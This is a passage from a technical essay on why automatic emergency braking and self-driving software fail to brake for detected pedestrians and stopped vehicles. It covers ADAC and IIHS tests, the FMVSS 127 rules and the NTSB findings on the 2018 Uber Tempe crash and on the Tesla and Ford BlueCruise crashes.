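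Kidd and Spivey cautiously favour the second explanation. They suggest the cars "may have viewed" the strips as separate pieces instead of a complete human form, but write that the reason is unclear. They also leave open whether the hardware is inadequate or the detection algorithms handle variety poorly. Kidd is a little more confident in the IIHS press release, saying that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors".

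ADAC suspects that the fault lies more in the software that classifies road users than in the cameras and other sensors. According to *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, its spokesman, Fabian Faehrmann, told the German news agency dpa-AFX that ADAC's experts presume reflective strips close to the ground confuse the systems. This would explain why the cars had trouble with the workwear, which has strips on the trousers, but not with the simple vest. But ADAC did not establish the cause in any of the cars, according to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*.

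The IIHS results fit ADAC's presumption only partly. The Honda did not respond at all to either the dummy with reflective strips or the one in the reflective jacket, although the jacket had nothing reflective near the ground. ADAC also gave its child dummy a school bag at the same time as the reflective clothes, and a bag changes a child's outline. A run with the bag and dark clothes would have separated the two effects.

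ADAC takes the Mercedes' success with the child as a sign that current technology can recognise such pedestrians, and argues that software updates could fix many of the other cars. That is plausible, but the other five cars may not have good enough sensors.

Reflective strips change a camera image far more than a radar echo. Two of the three cars in the IIHS test had radar, so at least one of the two that failed the test with the strips had it. If that car's radar detected the dummy, the car may have required the camera to confirm the detection before braking. The agreement check would then have rejected a correct detection. But radar echoes from people are weak, so the radar may also have missed the dummy. ADAC's results do not show which happened, because both camera-only cars and cars with radar failed.

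Reflective strips low on the trousers could also cause a detection to fail a size check. If their glare hid the feet, the software could miscalculate the pedestrian's distance and therefore height, as it does when a parked car hides someone's legs. No tester has checked this, but the manufacturers could do so by reading the detector's output from the same runs.

Despite these results, ADAC still recommends reflective clothing. By its figures, a driver in poor visibility notices a person in dark clothes from about 25 metres and a person in reflective clothes from up to 140 metres. For a driver who is paying attention, the extra distance outweighs the risk that the automatic brake fails. The balance would be different for a driverless car, where only the software can react.

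### Fog, rain and low sun

An earlier ADAC test, from spring 2026, comes closer to separating detection from response. In the engineering company AVL's weather hall, ADAC could repeat the same fog, heavy rain or glare for each car. *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, by the dummies' supplier 4activeSystems, describes the set-up, and the Hungarian news site Origo reports the results.

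Every car made at least one mistake. The Mercedes CLA did best and recognised the dummy reliably even in dense fog, but in one run it recognised the dummy, began to brake, then released the brakes and ran it over. The camera-only Tesla recognised the dummy in all conditions but did not react to it in several runs. A Nio with lidar did poorly in dense fog. The BYD's system hardly worked in rain or fog, and the car did not warn the driver of this.

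In the Mercedes run, the detector must have found something, because the car started to brake. A check may then have lowered the object's credibility, which would be a false rejection. Alternatively, the detector may have lost the dummy for several frames, or the software may have predicted that the dummy would leave the car's path in time. Neither of these would be a false rejection.

The Tesla runs look like suppression, where the software detects the dummy but blocks the braking. The strength of this evidence depends on how ADAC knew that the car had recognised the dummy. If ADAC relied on the driver's screen, where Teslas draw nearby pedestrians, the runs show only that some part of the software had found the dummy. The emergency brake may use a stricter threshold or even a separate detector. The software could also have detected the dummy correctly but miscalculated its path.

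### Driving at things that are not hazards

A car that braked for everything would pass every pedestrian test. FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking that NHTSA adopted in 2024, therefore includes two tests in which the car must not brake hard.

In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadwork trenches. The plate is 25 millimetres thick and harmless to drive over, but it can return a strong radar echo. In the other, the car drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The radar and camera detect both parked cars correctly, and the software must determine that the path between them is clear. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration the driver is already causing.

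A car can easily pass the plate test by ignoring stationary objects that only the radar detects. But it could then also ignore a stopped vehicle that the camera fails to recognise. FMVSS 127 limits this shortcut by also requiring the car to avoid a stationary vehicle ahead. However, that test vehicle is easy to recognise from behind, so a car that ignores only unusual vehicles, or vehicles at unusual angles, could still pass both tests.

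Neither false-activation test includes anything that resembles a person, so a car could pass both and still brake for a figure on a billboard or a reflection in a shop window. Tightening a pedestrian check to reject such false detections would not improve the car's results in these two tests and might worsen them in the pedestrian tests. The standard therefore mainly encourages engineers to accept more pedestrian detections. The incentive to reject false ones has to come from customers, recalls and NHTSA's power to treat excessive false braking as a defect.

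### Speeds, deadlines and a proposed delay

FMVSS 127 requires automatic braking to work at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles ahead and up to 45 mph (72 km/h) for pedestrians (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A manufacturer may therefore still switch off the response to pedestrians above 45 mph, though Toyota and Genesis already publish higher limits, of 80 and 85 km/h respectively. The tests in which the car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead go up to about 62 mph (100 km/h).

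On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The old deadlines remain until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although the headline of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as done. The carmakers' legal challenge to the standard was on hold when Nelson Mullins reviewed it earlier in the year.

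NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the reason was that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary government tests, 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency also doubts that all new models could comply by 2029 and worries that some would be barred from sale.

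Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension an "unnecessary delay". The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that about 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the industry had more than five years to prepare. The group also finds it odd that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

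Equipping a car with AEB is much easier than making it avoid all contact in the dark, so the 90 per cent figure does not refute NHTSA's argument. The Honda and the Mazda in the IIHS test both had AEB. But NHTSA has not shown that two more years will solve the problem. Manufacturers could pass more of the low-light tests by relaxing their plausibility checks, which would cause more needless braking, or by improving their sensors and detectors, which takes longer. The public evidence does not show whether the main limit is the checks or the sensors and detectors.

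The notice also includes a request for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. NHTSA had no such data when it adopted the standard, and neither did the carmakers who predicted an increase. If manufacturers now supply counts, outsiders could use measured numbers in the break-even calculation for the first time.

### How little a few successful runs can prove

Suppose a car avoids the dummy in every run of a test. With 95 per cent confidence, its true failure rate in that situation could still be as high as:

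> upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of runs)

For two runs the limit is 78 per cent, and for three it is 63 per cent. A car that fails one time in five has an even chance of passing three runs in a row. The Subaru's single collision in 53 runs gives an upper limit of 8.6 per cent, if its runs are treated as independent samples of one situation. That is a good result for a track test, but the test could not distinguish between a check that rejects 1 per cent of pedestrians and one that rejects 5 per cent, and the earlier worked example depended on that difference.

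These limits cover all causes of a collision combined, including false rejections, but not rejections that end early enough for the car to stop in time. If a check discards the dummy for half a second when the car is 30 metres away, the car can still stop in time at 40 km/h but not at 70 km/h.

Proving that needless braking is rare takes even more driving. In the worked example, the rule left 10 needless brakings per million kilometres. To confirm a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would have to drive about 300,000 kilometres without any. A thousand track runs of 200 metres each would cover only 200 kilometres. Tests with the plate and the parked cars can show that a car handles two known causes of false braking, but they can't be used to estimate how often it brakes needlessly for other reasons.

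More runs with the same dummy would not show how a system responds to pedestrians who look different. IIHS dresses its standard dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, and Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, does not vary the clothing either. The Honda CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-best grade, in the regular IIHS night rating, but it hit the dummy in most runs when the dummy wore other clothes. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their algorithms too narrowly, and recommend more varied clothing.

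The tests cover an equally narrow range of sizes. The usual child dummy represents a seven-year-old and is about 1.15 metres tall. Several owner's manuals warn that the system may not detect pedestrians under about 1 metre. A car that rejects any pedestrian detection shorter than 1 metre could therefore stop for the child dummy in every test but fail to brake for many three-year-olds.

A test track also fits the assumptions behind many plausibility checks. It is flat, and the car carries no heavy luggage, so the camera's estimates of distance and height are about as accurate as they can be. If the car's nose pointed half a degree too high, the earlier formula would give the child dummy at 40 metres a height of 0.93 metres, and the same minimum height would reject it. In the IIHS test the dummy used a crosswalk, so a rule that requires more evidence for people crossing elsewhere would have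 had no effect.

Testers could look for a height limit without seeing the software by running dummies of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres under otherwise identical conditions. If the car always stopped for the taller ones and never for the shortest, a fixed limit would be the most likely cause. A detector trained on too few pictures of small children would probably get worse more gradually as the dummies got shorter.

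## The Tempe crash of 2018: a pedestrian detected but not acted on

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave the car's internal logs, which outsiders rarely see, to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The logs show that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her and tracked her until the impact.

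### What the software made of her

The timeline below comes from the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 107 metres ahead of the car and 3 metres out from the central reservation, walking from left to right. The car was in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Other events |
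|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Unknown (lidar) | Stationary | Software treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Movement history lost |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | History lost at each switch |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | History lost |
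| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | History lost; software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round her no longer possible; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Pause ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The car travelled at about 45 mph (72 km/h) for most of this time. It then slowed slightly, only because its route included a right turn ahead, and hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

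The software never predicted that Herzberg would cross the road. It gave each vehicle or bicycle a "goal", usually to follow its lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. That is why, 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. The plan would have worked for a stationary object, but within 0.3 seconds she had moved too far into the lane.

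### The crossing rule

According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Herzberg was about 115 metres from the nearest one. Such a rule would be a plausibility check in the strict sense, since it would reject a class because the object was in an implausible place.

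The NTSB's documents indicate that the software could classify people as pedestrians even away from crosswalks. The *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the NTSB's investigation, explains that the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal. It could still predict their path from their observed speed, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The final report also states that the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to cross mid-block.

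The confusion probably comes from another sentence in both documents, which says that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. That sentence alone supports IEEE Spectrum's version, but elsewhere the NTSB attributes the misclassification to the general difficulty of identifying objects, and the detailed description of the software fits the weaker version better.

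In the weaker version, the crossing rule is an assumption about behaviour that resembles a plausibility check. It made the software less likely to predict that a pedestrian would step into the car's path, but it did not test whether Herzberg was real or remove her from the list of objects.

Removing this weaker rule alone would probably not have saved her. It applied to pedestrians, and the software had classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. If IEEE Spectrum's version is right, removing the rule might have let the software classify her as a pedestrian, but we cannot tell from the logs whether it would have done so. A person pushing a bicycle is an unusual shape, and the software might still have classified her as a bicycle.

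### The lost movement history

Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it lost the information that would have shown Herzberg walking across the road. This was a tracking fault rather than a plausibility check, because the software did not test or reject any detection.

Judging by the lane widths, she covered about 9 metres in 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace. According to *How does a robocar see a pedestrian*, a commentary on the crash, lidar typically scans ten times a second, and a few positions are enough to work out direction and speed. The commentary adds that software should not normally lose track of a slow pedestrian with nothing else nearby.

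Keeping the history might still not have been enough. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently classified Herzberg as a bicycle, so it had about a second of unbroken history. She was walking across the road throughout, yet the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It seems to have given the lane-following goal more weight than her observed movement. If so, the software needed both to keep her history and to give it more weight than the goal.

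A correct prediction would have left the car ample time to stop. It was 74 metres from the point of collision 3.9 seconds before impact, and steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² from its recorded speed would have stopped it in that distance. At 2.5 seconds before impact, about 4.2 m/s² would have been enough, though somewhat more would have been needed if the braking force built up gradually. Both braking rates are estimates from the logs, not NTSB findings, but they are well below the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed its software to use.

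### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then held back the planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. According to the NTSB timeline, the software alerted the operator only when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, although IEEE Spectrum reports that it did so when the pause began.

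This rule combines suppression with a confirmation requirement. The software kept Herzberg on its list of detected objects and calculated that the car was about to hit her, but delayed its response in case of a false alarm.

After the pause, the software braked hard only if its permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe. These rules made hard braking almost impossible in an emergency, which by definition already required more braking than the software was allowed to use. A second later the car was closer, so an obstacle still in its path required even harder braking. The software could therefore brake hard only if the danger had eased during the pause, for instance because a pedestrian had almost walked clear.

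Removing only the one-second pause would have made little difference in Tempe. The permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software would still have sounded its alert and begun the gradual slowdown, just a second earlier. The operator might have reacted slightly sooner, but she would have had only 1.2 seconds before impact.

If Uber had also allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 mph (48 km/h), allowing for its slight deceleration before the turn. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Braking could increase by only 5 m/s² per second, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s². With the faster build-up that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph (35 km/h).

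Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on that road. If it had reached that level instantly, it would have needed about 21 of the 22 metres to stop. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so a low-speed collision would have been more likely than stopping in time. These are also estimates, and they leave out any extra time Herzberg would have had to get out of the way. They suggest that the pause, the ban on braking just to reduce severity and the slow build-up of braking together turned a possibly survivable collision into one at almost full speed. But the system had already lost more than four seconds because it failed to predict her path.

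### Uber's reasons for holding back

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the pause because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. According to an earlier account quoted by METRO Magazine, emergency braking was disabled to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

Uber had a practical reason to worry about sudden stops. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many, if any, followed needless braking.

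The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in software still under development. It objected that Uber combined the pause with software that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, and had too few other protections. The design relied on the operator to recognise every real emergency.

### The new software

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed each of the rules described above:

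| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
| No goal of crossing mid-block | Pedestrians may have that goal |
| A change of class discards the movement history | The software keeps all previous positions |
| One-second pause in an emergency | No pause |
| No hard braking just to reduce severity | Hard braking even if a crash is unavoidable |
| Braking builds up at no more than 5 m/s² per second | Limit raised to 20 m/s² per second |

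Uber removed the pause gradually, testing shorter ones first. It reported that false alarms and needless hard braking had not increased. If so, Uber could control these problems without the pause. But it ran the new tests on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop, compared with 29 metres at 45 mph, so fewer situations become emergencies. The result does not show that Uber could have removed the pause safely at the speeds it had used in Tempe.

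Uber also ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross the road and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

This is plausible, given how little braking the car needed at that distance. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely. The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation cannot show how much each corrected rule contributed. The early recognition of Herzberg as a pedestrian may have mattered most, and it could have come from a better classifier instead of any change to the rules.

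### The operator, the factory brakes and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Records showed that her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash. The software rules mattered as much as they did because they depended on an operator who was not watching the road.

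Volvo's own emergency braking might have been another safeguard, but it switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. Uber and Volvo explained that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, braking delayed the car long enough for Herzberg to walk out of its path in 17 variations, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling slightly faster than the system's stated limit of 43 mph for pedestrians. However, a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, with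 a dummy pushing a bicycle, also ended with either no collision or a much slower one. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's system switched on.

The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the self-driving group had a technical team for system safety but no separate operational safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber said in a statement that it had safety policies and procedures, though not a formal plan (Beene and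 Levin, 2019, *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*).

The NTSB also counted Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. Her blood tests found methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment. But people crossing mid-block were a foreseeable hazard. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to respond to that situation.

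## Crashes into stopped vehicles and crossing trucks

Uber's test software delayed emergency braking because it raised too many false alarms. Production cars have a similar problem with stationary objects. Most that their radar detects are harmless, so manufacturers make the software less likely to brake for them. In several fatal crashes, the car hit a stopped vehicle or a truck crossing the road.

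### Why radar confuses a stopped car with a bridge

Radar measures how fast an object approaches well, but this speed does not distinguish a stopped car from fixed objects. If a car is travelling at 110 km/h and a lorry ahead is travelling at 90 km/h, the lorry approaches at 20 km/h, so radar can distinguish it from fixed objects. A stopped car approaches at 110 km/h, and so do road signs, bridges, crash barriers and steel plates in the road.

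The software could tell an overhead sign from a vehicle on the road by position, but the angles are small. A sign 5.5 metres above the road is 5 metres higher than a radar mounted half a metre up. From 150 metres away, that is an angle of less than 2 degrees, and many car radars measure height poorly or not at all. From 50 metres the angle is almost 6 degrees, but at 110 km/h the car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds.

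On a bend, roadside objects can also be straight ahead of the car. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the dimensions of a curve in Philadelphia where a Ford hit a stopped car. A radar beam pointing straight ahead from the left lane would hit the steel median barrier after roughly 100 metres.

The NTSB notes that because of such false detections, manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected. The same can happen with a truck crossing at right angles, because its sideways movement hardly changes its distance from the car and the radar registers it as almost stationary.

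### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) near Williston, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. A truck turned left across its path, and neither the car nor its driver braked. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and did not identify this one. The car's data contain no sign that it recognised the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but not in the last 95 seconds.

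NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains why the emergency brake, which required the radar and camera to agree, was unlikely to work. The camera software recognised vehicles from a large collection of images of their rears, so the side of a trailer did not count as a true target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

These limits were normal at the time. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers, and none had designed the emergency braking in cars up to the 2016 model year to respond to crossing vehicles. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target. An industry project had reported in 2011 that systems usually recognised such targets very late or not at all, and that braking for them was hard to balance against false activations.

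Tesla, not the investigators, offered a different explanation, that the radar mistook the trailer for an overhead sign. Shortly after NHTSA opened its investigation, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that the radar "tunes out" anything that looks like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. A Tesla blog post also said that Autopilot had not detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky, which suggests that the camera missed it.

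Musk's explanation is physically plausible, because a trailer's side is high off the ground and a crossing truck looks almost stationary to radar. But he was describing how the radar software generally worked, and he published no data showing that it had received and discarded an echo from this truck. The NTSB's finding doesn't rule this out, because the software could have discarded the echo before identifying any object.

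If Musk was right, the radar software rejected a correct detection. But removing the filter for overhead signs would probably not have made the car brake, because braking also required a matching detection from the camera.

### Tesla's list of harmless objects

In September 2016, Tesla released version 8.0 of its software, which NHTSA says improved emergency braking and cruise control. Tesla explained in a blog post that the car could now brake for an object that only the radar had detected, so the software needed another way to recognise false alarms.

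The new software compared several radar snapshots, taken a tenth of a second apart, with the car's speed and expected path. Like other confirmation rules, this does not help with lasting echoes, such as the one a bridge produces in every snapshot. If the road dips under a bridge, or a sign stands at the top of a rise, the car can appear to be heading straight for it. Tesla wrote that satellite positioning did not measure height accurately enough to determine whether the car would pass underneath.

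Tesla's solution was to list the locations of harmless stationary objects. At first, its cars would only record stationary radar objects and compare when the software would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to the list. Once Tesla could see from the data that false braking would be rare, cars would begin to brake gently for objects that were not on the list, and brake harder as the software became more certain of a collision.

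This approach uses evidence about a particular bridge instead of dismissing every stationary echo, but the list might also cause the software to ignore something else in the same place. If a lorry breaks down under a listed bridge, its echo comes from almost the same position as the bridge's. The software would have to detect that the echo had become stronger, closer or lower, and a radar that measures height poorly might not show the difference. If the software ignored every echo within 20 metres of a listed object, it would be blind to a 40-metre stretch of road, which a car at 110 km/h covers in 1.3 seconds.

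A list can also go out of date. Roadworks may shift a lane towards a barrier that thousands of cars have passed safely. The software may also list a car parked partly in the lane as harmless if it can't distinguish drivers steering round the car from drivers passing safely under a sign. Tesla did not publish enough detail to show how its software handled these cases.

Tesla planned to brake at full strength only when the software was about 99.99 per cent certain of a collision. If braking were a single decision, the threshold formula from Motro and colleagues would justify this only if a false alarm were 9,999 times as harmful as a missed collision. That ratio overstates Tesla's preference, because the car would already have been braking more gently at lower levels of certainty, but the design still gave a lot of weight to avoiding needless hard braking.

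The NTSB investigated a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle. That vehicle changed lanes, revealing a parked fire engine, and the Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph (50 km/h). Stationary vehicles are therefore also a problem below motorway speeds. When the vehicle ahead moves aside, the software has little time to confirm what was hidden behind it.

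In March 2019, almost three years after the Williston crash, a Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. The crash shows that crossing trucks remained a problem, though it is not a direct test of the 2016 redesign because the Model 3 had newer hardware.

### Ford's rule for stopped vehicles

Ford provides the clearest public example of a rule against responding to stationary vehicles. Its BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways if they keep watching the road. In early 2024, two 2022 Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hands-free hit stopped vehicles at night, killing three people.

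Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above a certain speed. That threshold is 65 mph (105 km/h) according to the NTSB and 62 mph (100 km/h) according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). Neither explains the difference. Both cars were travelling at over 70 mph, which is above both thresholds.

According to the NTSB, a vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving. The rule therefore suppresses the cruise control's response to a car that had already stopped when the Ford's sensors first detected it, but not to a car that brakes to a halt while the Ford is following it.

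Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge supports, and about how sudden, needless braking would affect surrounding traffic. At higher speeds, the software has to select its target from farther away, which makes errors more likely. Ford said its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry.

The point about distance is sound. If the cruise control brakes at 3 m/s², a fairly firm rate for normal driving, it needs about 128 metres to stop from 62 mph and 186 metres from 75 mph. But braking too late to stop would still reduce the impact speed. A car travelling at 75 mph that began braking at that rate 150 metres from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 33 mph.

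Ford has not published how often its sensors mistake signs and bridges for vehicles, so outsiders can't calculate whether the rule prevents more harm than it causes. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but does not mention that above a certain speed the system ignores stationary vehicles. A driver who has seen it stop behind other cars has little reason to expect this.

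### San Antonio

On 24 February 2024, at 9.48 pm, one of the Fords was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The Ford hit it without braking and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Shortly before the crash, another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

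The Ford's emergency braking was switched on but never requested braking. The NTSB interprets this as a failure to detect the hazard. However, the module that should have recorded what the radar and camera detected saved nothing, possibly because the crash cut its power. The sensors may have missed the Honda or detected it with too little confidence to trigger emergency braking.

### The Philadelphia log

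The second crash happened at 3.16 am on 3 March 2024, on a motorway in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford travelling at about 72 mph (116 km/h) hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

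This time the module recorded the last two seconds. The table shows the combined radar and camera data published by the NTSB for the lead vehicle, meaning the one the software classified as ahead in the Ford's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Lead vehicle | Distance ahead | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Moving | 71 m | 4.7 m to the right |
| 1.8 | Moving | 71 m | 5.1 m to the right |
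| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | | |
| 0.4 | Stationary | 15 m | 0.5 m to the left |
| 0.2 | Stationary | 8 m | 0.8 m to the left |
| 0 | Stationary | 0 m | 1.0 m to the left |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars, and the stationary one was the Elantra. The software requested a collision warning for the driver only in the last 0.2 seconds and never requested emergency braking.

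Ford's emergency braking requires a confidence level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The logged level was 0 throughout, so even a much lower threshold would have made no difference. The moving Genesis was real but also scored 0, so a score of 0 does not necessarily mean that the software detected nothing.

The camera software never registered a threat. The NTSB therefore thinks that the radar made the detection at 0.4 seconds, and that the system may not have treated a radar signal alone as enough for emergency braking. If so, an agreement check rejected a correct detection, or at least kept the car from acting on it.

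A low-resolution camera image saved one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres ahead and what appears to be a person beside it. The camera software may have failed to recognise the car, or may have recognised it but not treated it as a threat. The person could not have triggered emergency braking either, because Ford's pedestrian detection works only up to 50 mph.

The car tracked several objects, but this module recorded only the lead vehicle, so the log can't show whether the early failure was a miss or a false rejection. The radar may have received echoes from the Elantra before the last 0.4 seconds, and the software may have filtered them out or failed to assign them to the Ford's lane. The Genesis may also have hidden the Elantra until shortly before the crash.

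### Why removing one rule might not have been enough

Two separate rules could prevent braking even after the sensors had detected a vehicle. At high speed, the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles, however clearly the sensors detected them. The emergency braking system had no such speed limit, but it required high confidence from the combined radar and camera data.

In Philadelphia, removing the cruise control rule would have changed nothing during the last two seconds unless the software had also detected the Elantra earlier. The software was tracking no lead vehicle for most of that time, and 0.4 seconds is far too short for normal cruise control braking. The rule might have mattered before the recording began, but only if the sensors had a clear view past the Genesis.

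Removing the confidence requirement would not have been enough to prevent the crash either, because the car also needed to detect the stationary vehicle earlier. If the car had started emergency braking as soon as the vehicle appeared in the log, it would have slowed by only about 7 mph before impact. This estimate assumes, as the NTSB did in a similar calculation, that braking takes 0.2 seconds to reach 1 g (9.8 m/s²).

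The case that the cruise control rule mattered is stronger in San Antonio, because the road was straight and no vehicle seems to have blocked the view. If the sensors detected the Honda from far enough away, the rule could have prevented the car from slowing in time. But the emergency braking, which was not subject to that rule, also did not respond, even at close range. This suggests that the sensors never detected the Honda with high confidence. Without the rule, the car might still have braked gently on weaker evidence, but the missing data make it impossible to know.

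Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar and camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed in the dark. According to the manual, emergency braking for stationary vehicles is available up to the car's top speed, although darkness and other conditions can reduce performance. The confidence requirement therefore acted much like a lower speed limit on emergency braking, and the manual did not mention this limit.

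### The drivers' part

In both cases, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. The San Antonio driver had been looking at the central screen to follow directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for at most about a second. The car had warned him twice to watch the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but a 0.2-second glance was enough to reset its timer.

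The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and possibly cannabis, and was probably using her phone. She held what looked like a phone above the steering wheel, so the car's monitoring camera recorded her as looking at the road. She was also driving about 27 mph over the 45 mph roadworks limit.

Ford's cruise control can cap the car's speed at a set margin above the posted limit, but BlueCruise works without this function. Even with it, the driver could have chosen a margin of 20 mph and travelled at 65 mph. By NHTSA's figure, the cruise control would still not have responded to the stopped cars at that speed, though 65 mph is exactly the cutoff the NTSB gives.

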